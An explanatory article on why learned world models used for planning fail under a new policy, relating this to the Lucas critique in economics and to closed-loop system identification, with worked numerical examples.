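# Why learned world models break once a planning policy acts on them

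## World models, planners and the two policies involved

In machine learning, a world model, also called a dynamics model or transition model, is a learned model that predicts what will happen next given the current situation and an action. Robots, game-playing agents and web-browsing agents use world models to plan. They try out actions inside the model, compare the predicted outcomes, and use the comparison to choose what to do in the real environment.

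A world model is trained on records of what happened while a person, an older controller or an earlier version of the same agent was acting. The planner then uses the model to find a different policy, and the model's predictions often fail under that policy. The Lucas critique in economics is a closely related argument that relations estimated under one policy need not hold under another.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward, a world model is usually a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues note in *World Models* (2026). Others use the term for video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Taking actions as input makes a model useful for planning. A model that predicts the next frame from earlier frames alone averages over the behaviour in its data, as Zhu explains in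 *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), so it gives a planner little basis for comparing actions.

### A shop with room for two

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a shop that sells one kind of item and has room for two. Each evening the shopkeeper counts the stock and decides how many to order. The delivery arrives before the customers do. Total demand is then zero items with probability 0.1, one with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.2.

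The stock is the state, s, which describes the situation and includes the information needed for the decision. The order is the action, a. The reward, r, is a number that scores a single step. In this shop, it is minus one for each unit ordered, minus the square of the gap between the units on the shelf and the units customers wanted. A policy, π, is a rule, such as "top the shelf up to two every evening", that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

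The transition function P(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Here it depends only on how many units are on the shelf once the delivery has come:

| On the shelf after the delivery | Chance that 0 are left | Chance that 1 is left | Chance that 2 are left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The return is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

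return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state under a given policy is the expected discounted return from that state onwards. An agent's effective horizon is, very roughly, the number of steps ahead that it takes into account. For a discount factor γ, this is 1/(1−γ), so an agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of ten steps. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) sets γ at 0.997 for Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its effective horizon is about 333 actions, or about seventeen seconds of play at twenty actions a second.

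Gammelli and colleagues use the table to compute the exact best policy for a three-evening problem, which is to order one unit when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. A real shopkeeper doesn't have this table and has only the order book to work from.

### Fitting the model

The order book is a log of transitions: the stock one evening, the order, the stock the next evening. To fit a world model is to choose a function f that takes s and a and returns a prediction of s′, such that the total one-step error over the log is as small as possible:

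L(f) = Σ ‖f(s, a) − s′‖², summed over every logged transition (s, a, s′)

The textbook's basic recipe is to run some base policy and record the transitions, fit the model by minimizing this loss, and then plan with the fitted model.

A model that minimises squared error predicts the average outcome. After a delivery that fills the shelf, it predicts that 0.9 of a unit will be left, even though stock comes in whole units. Many models therefore output probabilities, and training raises the probability they assign to what happened. With enough data, this recovers the whole row of the table. Either way, the model averages over anything its inputs leave out. *LeMémoire* (2026) considers environments in which friction, damping or motor delay varies between worlds and the agent cannot observe the difference. A model fitted to the pooled data by squared error predicts an average over the worlds consistent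 with its inputs.

Current systems apply the same kind of loss to richer states. A camera image holds far more detail than most decisions need, so many models first compress it into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) models, such as LeWorldModel, do this without reconstructing the image. So does TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control tasks such as moving a robot's joints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of TD-MPC2's training loss as the sum of the errors in the predicted reward, value and next latent state.

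The loss L(f) is a sum over the log, so each state-action pair is weighted by how often it occurs there. Pairs that the old policy produced every day dominate the fit, and the model can be very wrong about pairs that the old policy never produced without increasing L(f).

### Three ways to use it

To predict more than one step ahead, the software feeds the model's prediction back in as the new state and repeats. The resulting chain of predicted steps is called a rollout. Small errors compound along the rollout, as Janner warned in *Model-based reinforcement learning* (2020). This is one reason planners often keep rollouts short or check them against reality as they go.

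One use of a world model is to search over sequences of actions. For three evenings in the shop there are at most 27 sequences of orders, and a planner can try them all. A robot arm has infinitely many, so the planner samples. The simplest method draws sequences at random and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method goes on from there: it draws new sequences near the best ones, scores those, and repeats. Other planners improve a sequence by gradient descent through the model, the approach that *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) studies. In the TD-MPC family, to which TD-MPC2 belongs, the score of a three-step sequence is

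r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

where the model predicts the rewards and the final state, and a learned value function V estimates everything beyond. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, describe what happens next: the agent executes only the first action of the refined plan, observes the result and plans again. This is model predictive control. Nobody writes down a rule for what to do in each state, but the procedure as a whole picks an action in every state it meets, so it is a policy like any other. Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2, plans in the same manner with a single model that takes language instructions and covers hundreds of tasks, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

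Searching afresh at every step takes a lot of computation. The alternative is to train a policy on rollouts imagined by the model, an idea that goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm of the early 1990s. In Dreamer 4, a recent example, Hafner and colleagues first train the world model on video with mouse and keyboard actions, then add components that imitate the recorded players and predict reward. In the last phase, the policy trains without interacting with the real game, on rollouts that begin from moments in the recorded games. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts what follows, the reward predictor scores it, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards actions that did better than expected.

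The most limited use of a world model is to score a few candidate actions from another source. *Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) describes some self-driving systems in which a planner proposes several trajectories, a world model predicts what would follow from each, and the system ranks the trajectories by those predictions. The world model can also be a language model. Zhu lists WebDreamer and WebWorld among systems that use a language model to help an agent plan by predicting the consequences of an action.

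### The old policy and the new one

Each of these uses involves two policies. The data-collection policy, which textbooks often call the behaviour policy, produced the log and may be a mixture of many people and programs. The planning policy comes from search or training inside the model and then acts in the real environment. For Dreamer 4, the data-collection policy is the play of hired contractors who recorded 2,541 hours of Minecraft, and the log stays fixed throughout (offline reinforcement learning). In the TD-MPC family, the planner's own experience is added to the training data, so the data-collection policy is a blend of the planner's earlier versions. The two policies therefore differ less than in Dreamer 4, though each round of planning makes them diverge again.

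The planning policy is meant to differ from the policy that collected the data, since anyone content to keep acting as before would have no use for a model. Hafner and colleagues say that imagination training is meant to improve on the strategies in the dataset. The goal may also have changed since the data was recorded. *World Action Planner* (2026) analyses tasks that share one transition function and differ only in their rewards, so a model learned once can be used to plan for all of them. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) base a test on the same idea. They train world models on recordings of agents pushing a block to a target, then use the models to plan routes that avoid the block. The two tasks have the same physics but call for very different actions.

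In the shop example, the two policies can be far apart. Suppose the log comes from a cautious shopkeeper who tops the shelf up to two units every evening. The log contains three state-action pairs: ordering two with none in stock, ordering one with one in stock, and ordering none with two in stock. This policy costs 2.2 an evening on average, half for the orders and half for the mismatch with demand. The better policy keeps a single unit on the shelf, and its average cost settles at 1.2. It orders one unit when the stock is zero and nothing when the stock is one, and neither pair is in the log.

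Anyone who knows that stock falls by what customers buy could work out the demand from the old records and fill in the missing row of the table. A function fitted only to predict the next stock may not do this, because a function that returns the bottom row of the table regardless of the stock and the order fits this log as well as the true dynamics do. Yet it predicts that a shopkeeper who orders nothing for an empty shelf will have one unit the next evening with probability 0.7. Nam and colleagues note more generally that models can agree on the training data but disagree about new combinations of familiar states and actions.

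### Why a change of policy ought to be harmless

And yet there is a good argument that none of this should trouble a planner with the right model. Suppose the environment is fully observed, so that the recorded state contains everything relevant, and Markov, so that the past adds nothing once the present state is known. The probability of any course of events under policy π is then a product:

p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

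A new policy replaces every factor π and leaves every factor P unchanged. One unit on the shelf sells out with probability 0.9 regardless of who placed the order or why. A model with every entry of P correct would therefore predict the return of any policy correctly, including untried ones. The puzzle is why learned transition functions break when the policy changes, even though the true transition function does not depend on the policy.

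The argument rests on assumptions that can fail in four ways:

1. The state is not fully observed, and the model absorbs the old policy: if the shopkeeper orders two whenever a street fair is coming and the log never mentions fairs, large orders will seem to bring in customers.
2. The model is not correct everywhere, because coverage is missing: the plan leads to states and actions that the log does not contain, where the training loss placed no check on the predictions.
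3. The model's errors do not cancel out, because the planner selects among them: it takes whichever action has the highest predicted return, and so favours actions that the model overrates (model exploitation).
4. The transition function does not stay fixed, because other agents respond to the new policy: customers who find the shelf empty too often start going elsewhere, and the demand behind the table changes.

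A longer log from the same shopkeeper would reduce the random errors that a planner exploits, but it would not help with an unrecorded fair, an order the shopkeeper never places, or customers' reactions to something that has not happened yet.

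## The Lucas critique and what makes a model structural

Economists have long worried that people change their habits when a policy changes. By the 1960s governments were comparing policies by simulating them with large forecasting models, systems of equations that predicted consumption, investment, wages and prices from recent conditions. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas accepted that these models forecast well but argued that such simulations "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what the policies would do.

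### The argument of 1976

Lucas writes the economy as a difference equation:

y′ = F(y, x, θ, e)

Here y is the state of the economy in one period, y′ is its state in the next, and x is the set of outside influences, including government policy. The random shock is e, and θ is a list of parameters that economists estimate from past data. The equation is a transition function with the action among its inputs. To evaluate a policy, an economist chose a path for x, ran the equation forward and compared the outcomes, much as a planner scores rollouts.

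The method assumes that F and θ stay the same whatever path x takes. Under that assumption, accurate forecasts are good evidence that policy simulations are accurate too, because smaller shocks improve both next quarter's forecast and the simulated effect of a policy.

Lucas rejected the assumption that F and θ stay fixed when policy changes. The equations in F describe what people do, and households decide how much to spend, and firms how much to invest, based partly on what they expect future policy to be. Anyone who changes the policy while holding F and θ fixed is assuming that people go on expecting the old one. Lucas was concerned with the difference between the true structure before and after a policy change, not with estimation error, so even an economist who knew the earlier structure perfectly would make the wrong prediction.

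Lucas also explained why the forecasts were good. Forecasters ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted an intercept whenever recent errors ran in one direction. These habits make sense if θ drifts rather than staying constant. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model in which θ takes a random step each period. In that model, a forecaster who relies on recent data does well one quarter ahead, because θ has not had time to move far. Over a long horizon the steps accumulate without limit, so the error for next quarter can be small even when the long-run effects of a policy have infinite variance. Lucas thought that part of the drift came from people adapting to changes in the things they were trying to forecast, including policy. That part is systematic, so a simulation that leaves it out can be badly wrong.

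### Spending out of income

The simplest of Lucas's examples comes from Milton Friedman's theory of consumption. A household's income Y has a permanent part P, which it can count on, and a transitory part T, such as a bonus or a bad month. It bases its spending C on the permanent part:

Y = P + T

C = kP + u

The term u is random, and P, T and u are unrelated to one another. An economist who sees only income and spending, and regresses one on the other, finds this slope:

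Cov(C, Y) / Var(Y) = k · Var(P) / (Var(P) + Var(T))

The numerator contains only P because permanent income is the only component that income and spending share. Suppose that k is 0.9, the variance of permanent income is 4 and the variance of transitory income is 1. The slope is 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72, and the economist reports that households spend 72 cents of each extra dollar. The government then starts paying irregular bonuses and levying irregular surcharges, which raises the transitory variance to 4. The slope falls to 0.9 × 4/8 = 0.45. For a household whose income is $100 above average, the old equation predicts $72 of extra spending, but such households now spend an extra $45 on average. Another fifty years of data from before the change would only have made the estimate of 0.72 more precise.

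Whether the policy changes the household's decision rule depends on what the household can see. If it can tell its permanent income P from its transitory income T, its rule is C = kP + u before and after the policy, and an economist who had recorded P would have a relation that still holds. The regression fails in this case because it omits P. If the household sees only its total income Y, it has to infer P. With normally distributed incomes, measured from their average, its best guess is Y · Var(P) / (Var(P) + Var(T)), and it spends k times that. The regression again gives 0.72, but 0.72 is now the coefficient in the household's own decision rule, and the household changes it to 0.45 once it understands the new policy. Lucas had this second case in mind, where people know the true variances and act on them, an assumption that John Muth had named rational expectations.

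Muth also worked out a version that runs over time. If permanent income changes by small random steps, the best forecast of future income is a weighted average of past incomes, with weights that shrink geometrically. Spending then depends on current income and that average. An equation fitted to past behaviour will predict spending well until the government announces a permanent supplement of $100 a year. The household knows the supplement is permanent and raises its spending by $90 at once, but the equation treats it like any earlier rise of unknown duration. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights that halve each year, it predicts an increase of $47 in the first year and $69 in the second, gradually approaching $90. The error dies away in this case, but Lucas shows that it can persist. If the supplement grows exponentially, the ratio of the predicted response to the actual one settles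 at a number that can be above or below one.

The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit raises business investment, assuming that firms regard every change in the credit as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to disappear have a reason to invest now. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculates that a frequent but always brief credit would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect. He assumes that firms adjust their capital within a year, and says that a more realistic lag would probably reduce the ratio somewhat.

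### Two equations that fit equally well

Lucas's last example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for output and employment to be high when inflation is high. In his model, firms see the price of their own product before they know the general price level. When prices rise faster than they expected, they mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for what they sell, and produce more. Suppose that each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and that firms have come to expect inflation of 2%:

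output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − 2)

Now consider an economist who has never thought about expectations and fits a straight line to the same data:

output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1

These are the same equation, and no data from the 2% years can favour one reading over the other. Their predictions differ only when policy changes. If the central bank raises inflation to 6% permanently, the second economist, holding the intercept at −1, predicts that output will stay 2% above trend forever. The first predicts no gain once firms expect 6%. Thomas Sargent made the general point in 1976, as Vansteenberghe (2026) recounts in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*. Two equations can have identical residuals under the rule in force, even though only one of them still holds when the rule changes. The cautious shopkeeper's log was ambiguous in the same way,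 since a model that ignored the orders fitted it as well as the true dynamics did.

### Structural with respect to what?

Economists call a relation structural if it stays the same when policy changes. In an older, narrower sense, which Wold uses in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a structural system has one equation for each quantity the model explains, and those quantities can appear in one another's equations. Solving the system so that each quantity depends only on things already determined gives the reduced form.

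A market with a sales tax shows the difference between the structural and reduced forms of a model. Buyers want q = 10 − p units at price p, and sellers who pay a tax of t on each unit offer q = p − t. These equations are the structural form, with one for each side of the market. Solving them together gives the reduced form, p = 5 + t/2 and q = 5 − t/2. The coefficient of one half mixes the behaviour of both sides, and neither buyers nor sellers use it to decide how much to trade.

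In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked which of these relations would still hold if something else changed, and he called those relations autonomous. He compared the reduced form to a table of a car's speed at each throttle setting. The table is accurate and a driver can use it, but it doesn't show how fast the car would go with a different engine.

Jacob Marschak, whom Lucas credits with anticipating much of his argument, argued in the 1950s that how much structure an economist needs depends on the decision at hand. If the tax has varied in the past and the question is what another tax rate would do, the reduced form q = 5 − t/2 is enough, and the two curves behind it aren't needed. Suppose instead that there is no tax and the government caps the price at 4. Sellers offer 4 units and buyers want 6, so 4 are sold. The reduced form has no term for a price cap, so it still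 predicts 5. Vansteenberghe connects Marschak's maxim to the current practice of estimating only the combination of parameters that a question requires, which works for policy changes close to those already observed.

In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz made the definition relative to a set of interventions. A relation is structural with respect to the set if it stays the same under every intervention in it. The demand curve may well be structural with respect to a price cap. It is not structural with respect to a tax that the government announces a year ahead, because buyers stock up before it takes effect, which raises demand at every price. Calling a model structural is therefore incomplete without naming the interventions. The shop's table of probabilities is structural with respect to changes in how much the shopkeeper orders, but not with respect to a doubling of the price.

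Vansteenberghe points out that data from a single policy regime cannot establish such a claim. An economist can check a relation against past policy changes, and if it held through all of them, that is some reassurance. The claim remains a conjecture for changes that nobody has made. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, nevertheless counts defining causal parameters and analyzing what it takes to recover them from data among the major contributions of twentieth-century econometrics.

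### Putting a new policy into an old model

The benefit of giving a world model the action as a separate input shows up when the policy changes. Suppose the true transition is

s′ = G(s, a) = 0.9s + a

and that the old policy was a = −0.5s. Someone who ignores actions and fits the next state to the current one will find s′ = 0.4s. The fit is perfect, and it has the old policy inside it. Let the new policy be a = −0.2s. Starting from s = 10, the next state is now 7, and the fitted relation still gives 4. Someone who has learned G replaces the old policy with the new one and gets 7.

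*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) states this as a proposition about re-composition. If a policy affects the transition only through the action it picks, a model of G(s, a) predicts correctly under any new policy π′, but a model of the composite G(s, π(s)) is off by the distance between G(s, π′(s)) and G(s, π(s)). The proposition assumes that G has been learned. Control engineers study whether G can be learned from data recorded under a feedback policy, a problem they call closed-loop identification.

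Even a model that has learned G can fail, because G itself can change with the policy. Xu is writing about dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the course of an economy from the plans of the people in it. In these models, re-composition is exact for quantities that past decisions have already fixed, such as the stock of machines. But prices and exchange rates can jump today because of what people expect policy to be for years to come, so for these G changes with the policy. Suppose that the 0.9 in the example reflected people's confidence that the government would push back hard, and that it rises to 1 under the weaker policy. The next state is then 8. The composite model still gives 4, and the re-composed model gives 7, which is closer but still wrong. To get 8, the modeller has to work out afresh what people will do under the new rule, and Xu argues that more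 data from the old regime cannot replace that step.

Policy was already a separate input in Lucas's equation, as part of x, so a world model that takes actions as input is still open to the critique. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, also warn against thinking that replacing static predictions with dynamic models solves the problem. The Lucas critique was about dynamic models, and the macroeconomists of the time knew dynamic programming and optimal control well. The problem was that acting on a model can make the facts it was learned from no longer hold.

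Lucas did offer a repair. He suggested describing policy as a rule with parameters λ, and letting the behavioural parameters depend on them:

y′ = F(y, x, θ(λ), e)

A change in λ then affects both the government's actions and the way everyone else behaves. The task for econometrics is to estimate the function θ(λ). Lucas saw some hope of doing this for policy rules that people know and understand. He thought no conceivable model would work for improvised, unannounced policies, because nobody outside could tell what people expected. He concluded that a government that wants to forecast how citizens will respond to its policies must tell them what those policies are.

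### The dispute among economists

Most macroeconomists responded to the Lucas critique by building new models. According to *Economic World Model* (2026), the critique strengthened the case for models that derive decision rules from preferences, technology, constraints and expectations, beginning with the work of Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Others tried to fix the models they already had. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* proposes simulating existing models, including the large FRB-MIT-Penn model, on the assumption that people form their expectations rationally. It applies this method to different rates of money growth.

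In 1980, Christopher Sims instead proposed vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the recent past of all of them and impose very little theory. He answered Lucas by arguing that true changes of regime are rare. Most of a central bank's moves in a given month follow a pattern that people already know and have built into their expectations, so a model fitted to that pattern can predict the effect of one more move within it. To separate the effects of policy from the bank's usual response to the economy, researchers in this tradition look for policy shocks, the part of a policy move that this response does not explain.

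In 2003, Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed a way to judge how far that defence extends. They call an intervention modest if it gives people watching it no good reason to think the rule has changed. This depends on both the size of the intervention and how long it lasts. Suppose a central bank's surprises are independent from one quarter to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. One surprise of that size is unremarkable. Eight of them in the same direction add up to 2 points, where the typical total from chance alone would be about 0.7, and people will begin to suspect a new rule.

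An application in Kitagawa and Martinalli's *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) shows how quickly a planner can leave the modest range. They use a vector autoregression to choose the best path for the American interest rate over eight quarters from the start of 2006, assuming that each move takes the public by surprise. Both decision rules they compare call for much tighter policy than the Federal Reserve adopted. That would require large surprises for several quarters running, which they concede makes the assumption less credible, and so the model is a poor guide to the policy it was used to choose.

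More recent work tries to predict the effects of a rule change without a full structural model. Kitagawa and Martinalli credit the approach to 2023 papers by Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf, and by Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters. It applies to a large class of linear models, and it works if the rule affects the public's behavior only through the interest rates people expect. A researcher measures how the economy responds to a surprise in today's rate and to news about the rate one quarter ahead, two quarters ahead and so on. The researcher then combines these responses so that the expected rate path matches the one the new rule would produce. The combined response shows what would happen under the new rule. In principle, the method needs a separate shock for every horizon that matters, but Kitagawa and Martinalli's application has only three.

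Bormetti and Corsi (2022), in *A Lucas Critique Compliant SVAR model with Observation-driven Time-varying Parameters*, follow Lucas and estimate something like θ(λ) directly. In their vector autoregression, each period's shocks move the variables and also update the coefficients, using a rule fitted to the data. This lets behaviour respond to policy, but the rule can reflect only the responses found in past data, so the method offers little help with an untried type of policy.

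Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. The usual test takes a past change in policy and checks whether the other equations shifted with it. In the mid-1990s, Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence of such shifts. Vansteenberghe describes the later debate. Jesper Lindé objected in 2001 that the test cannot detect the problem in small samples. Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique was of modest importance for models of monetary policy, and thought it unlikely that a weak test explained the result. Between those two studies, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared models across breaks in monetary policy. Some forward-looking models, which are meant to stay stable when policy changes, appeared less stable than backward-looking models that fitted the data better. This suggests that an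 equation derived from a theory of optimal choice can still shift with policy if the theory is wrong.

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon applied the critique to Lucas's own method in 1984, arguing that comparing two permanent rules is inconsistent with rational expectations. In such a comparison, people under the first rule never consider that it might end, and after the switch they believe the second will last forever. Rational people who know that policy can change will assign some probability to each possible rule, so a switch is an event within a process they already have expectations about. Lucas's tax credit example already has this form, since the credit goes on and off with probabilities that firms know. He notes that his figure measures the effect of switching the credit on within that system, not the effect of introducing the system. A blog post, *All New Classical Models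 Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), goes further and calls it mind-boggling that Lucas's school considered its own models immune because their parameters describe only tastes, technology and resources.

Historians of the episode also disagree about its effects. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, blame the critique for helping to hold back the use of control theory in economics for two decades. They say Lucas exaggerated in claiming that nobody can identify how policy affects the economy while policy is also reacting to the economy. That doesn't fit the 1976 paper very well. Lucas sets simultaneous causation aside as too well understood to need comment, and his argument would hold even if every estimate were exact. John Taylor's 2013 lecture slides, *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, give some support to their view of the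 consequences, describing an impression of "mission impossible" that drew researchers away from monetary policy. Taylor still regards the critique as constructive, because each of Lucas's examples includes another way to do the calculation.

### How far the analogy holds

Lucas said his subject was the difference between the true structure before a policy change and the true structure after it. His criterion sorts the four failures of learned world models by whether the policy change altered the true structure. A second test is whether mixing some random actions into the old policy would have prevented the failure.

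| Failure | Does the true transition function change? | Nearest idea in economics | Would random actions under the old policy help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model absorbs the old policy | No | Endogeneity | Yes |
| The plan leaves the data | No | Extrapolation | Only for the states and actions they reach |
| The planner selects the model's errors | No | Choosing the best of many noisy estimates | Partly, by making the errors smaller |
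| Other agents respond | Yes, if they respond to the policy itself | The Lucas critique | No |

Only the response of other agents can fall under the Lucas critique proper, and whether it does depends on what they respond to. Customers who go elsewhere after finding the shelf empty too often are reacting to past events. If the shopkeeper adds the recent history of empty shelves to the state, the transition function is fixed again, and a model can learn it from data in which the shelf is sometimes empty. Now suppose the shopkeeper announces that from Monday the shop will stock one unit instead of two, and some customers stop coming before they have ever found the shelf empty. No record of past stock and orders contains that reaction. Random orders under the old policy would not reveal it either, because customers would treat each one as a one-off, just as the public treats a central bank's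 surprise.

The shopkeeper could treat the policy as an input, as Lucas did with λ, and learn how demand depends on it. The critique then becomes a coverage problem, because each policy regime counts as only one data point. A shop might try a dozen stocking rules in a year, while a country goes through only a handful of monetary regimes in a century.

The Lucas critique does not apply where nobody else is involved. A block on a table does not slide differently because the robot has a new plan, and the same is true of the terrain in Minecraft and most of the robotics tasks on which researchers test world models. A model that fails because a new policy takes it to unfamiliar states is wrong about a transition function that has not changed, and data from those states would correct it. Xu calls this shift in visited states the machine-learning form of the Lucas critique, but that label is too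 broad. Xu's remark about prices that depend on future policy is much closer to what Lucas meant. So is performative prediction, the study of forecasts that change what they forecast, which *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) links to the critique.

Model exploitation is further away still, since it would occur even in an economy whose citizens never looked ahead.

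The part of Lucas's argument that applies to all four failures is that accurate forecasts are poor evidence of accurate policy simulations. For Lucas, forecasts stay accurate because θ moves slowly while policy stays roughly the same, whereas a world model does well on held-out data because the same data-collection policy produced the training and test sets. Collecting new data under the planning policy and refitting the model does not fully solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces world models to a different branch of economics, the study of agents who estimate how their surroundings work, act on the estimate and then revise it. Such an agent can settle on a model that fits the data its own policy generates, but if none of the models it can represent is true, that policy may still not be the best one.

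The last failure, the unrecorded street fair, is the one most easily mistaken for the Lucas critique. The fitted model attributes sales caused by the fairs to large orders. It therefore fails once the shopkeeper stops ordering for fairs, even though customers have noticed no change and demand on fair days is the same as before. Economists call this problem endogeneity and were working on it decades before Lucas wrote. Unlike the problem Lucas described, it can be remedied by randomizing the orders. If the shopkeeper had tossed a coin each evening to decide how much to order, large orders would have been no more common before a fair than on any other night.

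## When the model absorbs the policy that produced its data

Xu's re-composition result, that a model with the action as a separate input can be reused under a new policy, assumes that the model has learned what the action does. But if the old policy chose its action from the state by a fixed rule, each state always appears with the same action, and no amount of such data can separate the action's effect from the state's. If the old policy was also responding to something that nobody recorded, the model can learn the wrong effect for an action.

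### A controller that hides its own effect

Let x be how far a balancing robot leans from upright, and u the push from its motor. The true system is

x′ = 1.2x + u + noise

so without the motor the lean grows by 20% a step. The old controller sets u = −0.7x. Substituting this into the first equation gives x′ = 0.5x + noise, and the robot stays up.

An engineer now takes the log of x, u and x′ and fits x′ = ax + bu. Since u equals −0.7x in every row, the fitted prediction is (a − 0.7b)x, and the data determine only that combination:

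a − 0.7b = 0.5

The true values, a = 1.2 and b = 1, satisfy this. So do (0.5, 0), in which the motor does nothing, and (0.15, −0.5), in which it pushes the wrong way. All three make identical predictions on every row, including rows held out for testing. The noise doesn't help distinguish them either, because when a random knock changes x, the controller changes u in exact proportion.

Fitting software has to return one pair, and it often picks the one with the smallest a² + b². Standard least-squares solvers do this when the answer isn't unique, and so does gradient descent started from zero. The smallest pair on the line is proportional to (1, −0.7), which gives a = 0.5/1.49 ≈ 0.34 and b = −0.35/1.49 ≈ −0.23. This pair fits the data as well as any pair can, but the control coefficient b has the wrong sign.

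A planner that uses (0.5, 0) predicts that the lean will halve each step whatever the motor does. If the objective penalizes motor effort at all, the planner will choose u = 0, and the real lean will grow by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about six, in ten steps. The minimum-norm pair is more dangerous. A planner using it would set u = 1.43x to cancel the lean in one step, but this would actually multiply the lean by 2.63 each step. Over ten steps the lean would grow by a factor of nearly 16,000, though the robot would fall before then.

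Engee's *Closed-loop identification*, a documentation page for engineering software, simulates the system from the previous section, x′ = 0.9x + u under u = −0.5x, with some measurement noise. The estimates are equally terrible with 80 time steps and with 8,000. Adding a large random signal to the controller's output makes all three estimation methods it compares work well, even with 80 steps. With stronger feedback and a random signal one-fiftieth the size, the results at 80 steps are poor again.

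The balancing robot shows how much randomness is enough. Let u = −0.7x + v, where v is random with standard deviation τ, and let the noise in the system have standard deviation σ. After N steps the standard error of b is approximately

σ / (τ√N)

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the uncertainty in b is about 1 after a hundred steps, which is as large as b. After ten thousand steps it falls to 0.1. With τ = 0, the formula gives an infinite uncertainty for every N, and control engineers call b unidentifiable in this case.

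Changing the control rule can also work, without deliberate noise. Suppose the controller ran for part of the time with the gentler rule u = −0.5x. Those rows show x′ = 0.7x, so a − 0.5b = 0.7. Subtracting the earlier equation leaves 0.2b = 0.2, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. A single fixed rule can also be enough if it is complicated. For example, if the controller responds to the previous reading of x instead of the current one, the noise that arrives between readings stops the two columns of data from being proportional. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, prove more generally that when the model class contains the true system, a controller complex enough relative to the model allows identification from the system's own noise, with no test signal.

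*Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback* (Anderson and Gevers, 1982) covers the case where nobody can inject a measurable test signal and the controller might be a human operator whose rule is unknown. Its method models inputs and outputs jointly and recovers the machine from the joint model. The method assumes that the inputs are not an exact function of the outputs, which rules out an operator who follows u = −0.7x perfectly but allows one who is a little inconsistent.

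### Demonstrations and missing action labels

A neural network trained on expert demonstrations has the same problem as the engineer wherever the expert always does the same thing. It can fit the data by predicting the usual next state without using the action it receives, as in the (0.5, 0) solution. Nam and colleagues describe this as action-conditioned prediction degenerating into behaviour prediction. To test for it, they held each training state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others from a fixed set, and measured how much the model's predicted representation changed.

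Across four simulated tasks, the model's predictions were less sensitive to the action in regions where the goal tightly constrained the expert. In a task with two rooms, for instance, the experts head for the narrow passage between them. Nam and colleagues note that low sensitivity doesn't by itself make a prediction wrong, since an action may really matter less in some places. The result is consistent with the degenerate solution but doesn't establish it.

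The ambiguity is greater when the recordings include no actions, as with most internet video. Latent action models are designed to infer the actions. An inverse model takes two consecutive frames and outputs a short code, and a forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Designers keep the code short so that it can't encode the whole second frame, and hope that it will represent the action.

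In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) replaced the neural networks in this scheme with linear maps so they could solve for the trained model exactly. In their setting, the next observation is the current one plus the effect of the action plus noise. The demonstrator's action has a deterministic part, computed from the observation, and a random part. They show that the forward model can learn any effects of the deterministic part that the code doesn't capture, which leaves the code with the random part.

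Suppose o and a are single numbers, with o′ = o + a and a = −0.7o + v. One model uses the action a as its code and computes o + a. Another uses v as its code and computes 0.3o + v. Both reconstruct every frame, so they have the same reconstruction loss. A tight limit on the code tends to favour the second model, because v varies less than a. If a planner sets that model's code to zero to represent "do nothing", the model instead predicts what happens when the demonstrator acts as usual.

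In simulations with 128-dimensional observations and eight-dimensional actions, Zhang and colleagues found that the code held less information about the action as the demonstrator became more deterministic. They recommend data from more random policies and suggest that expert trajectories alone may not be enough. The linear analysis doesn't cover practical latent action models, which are nonlinear and often use discrete codes.

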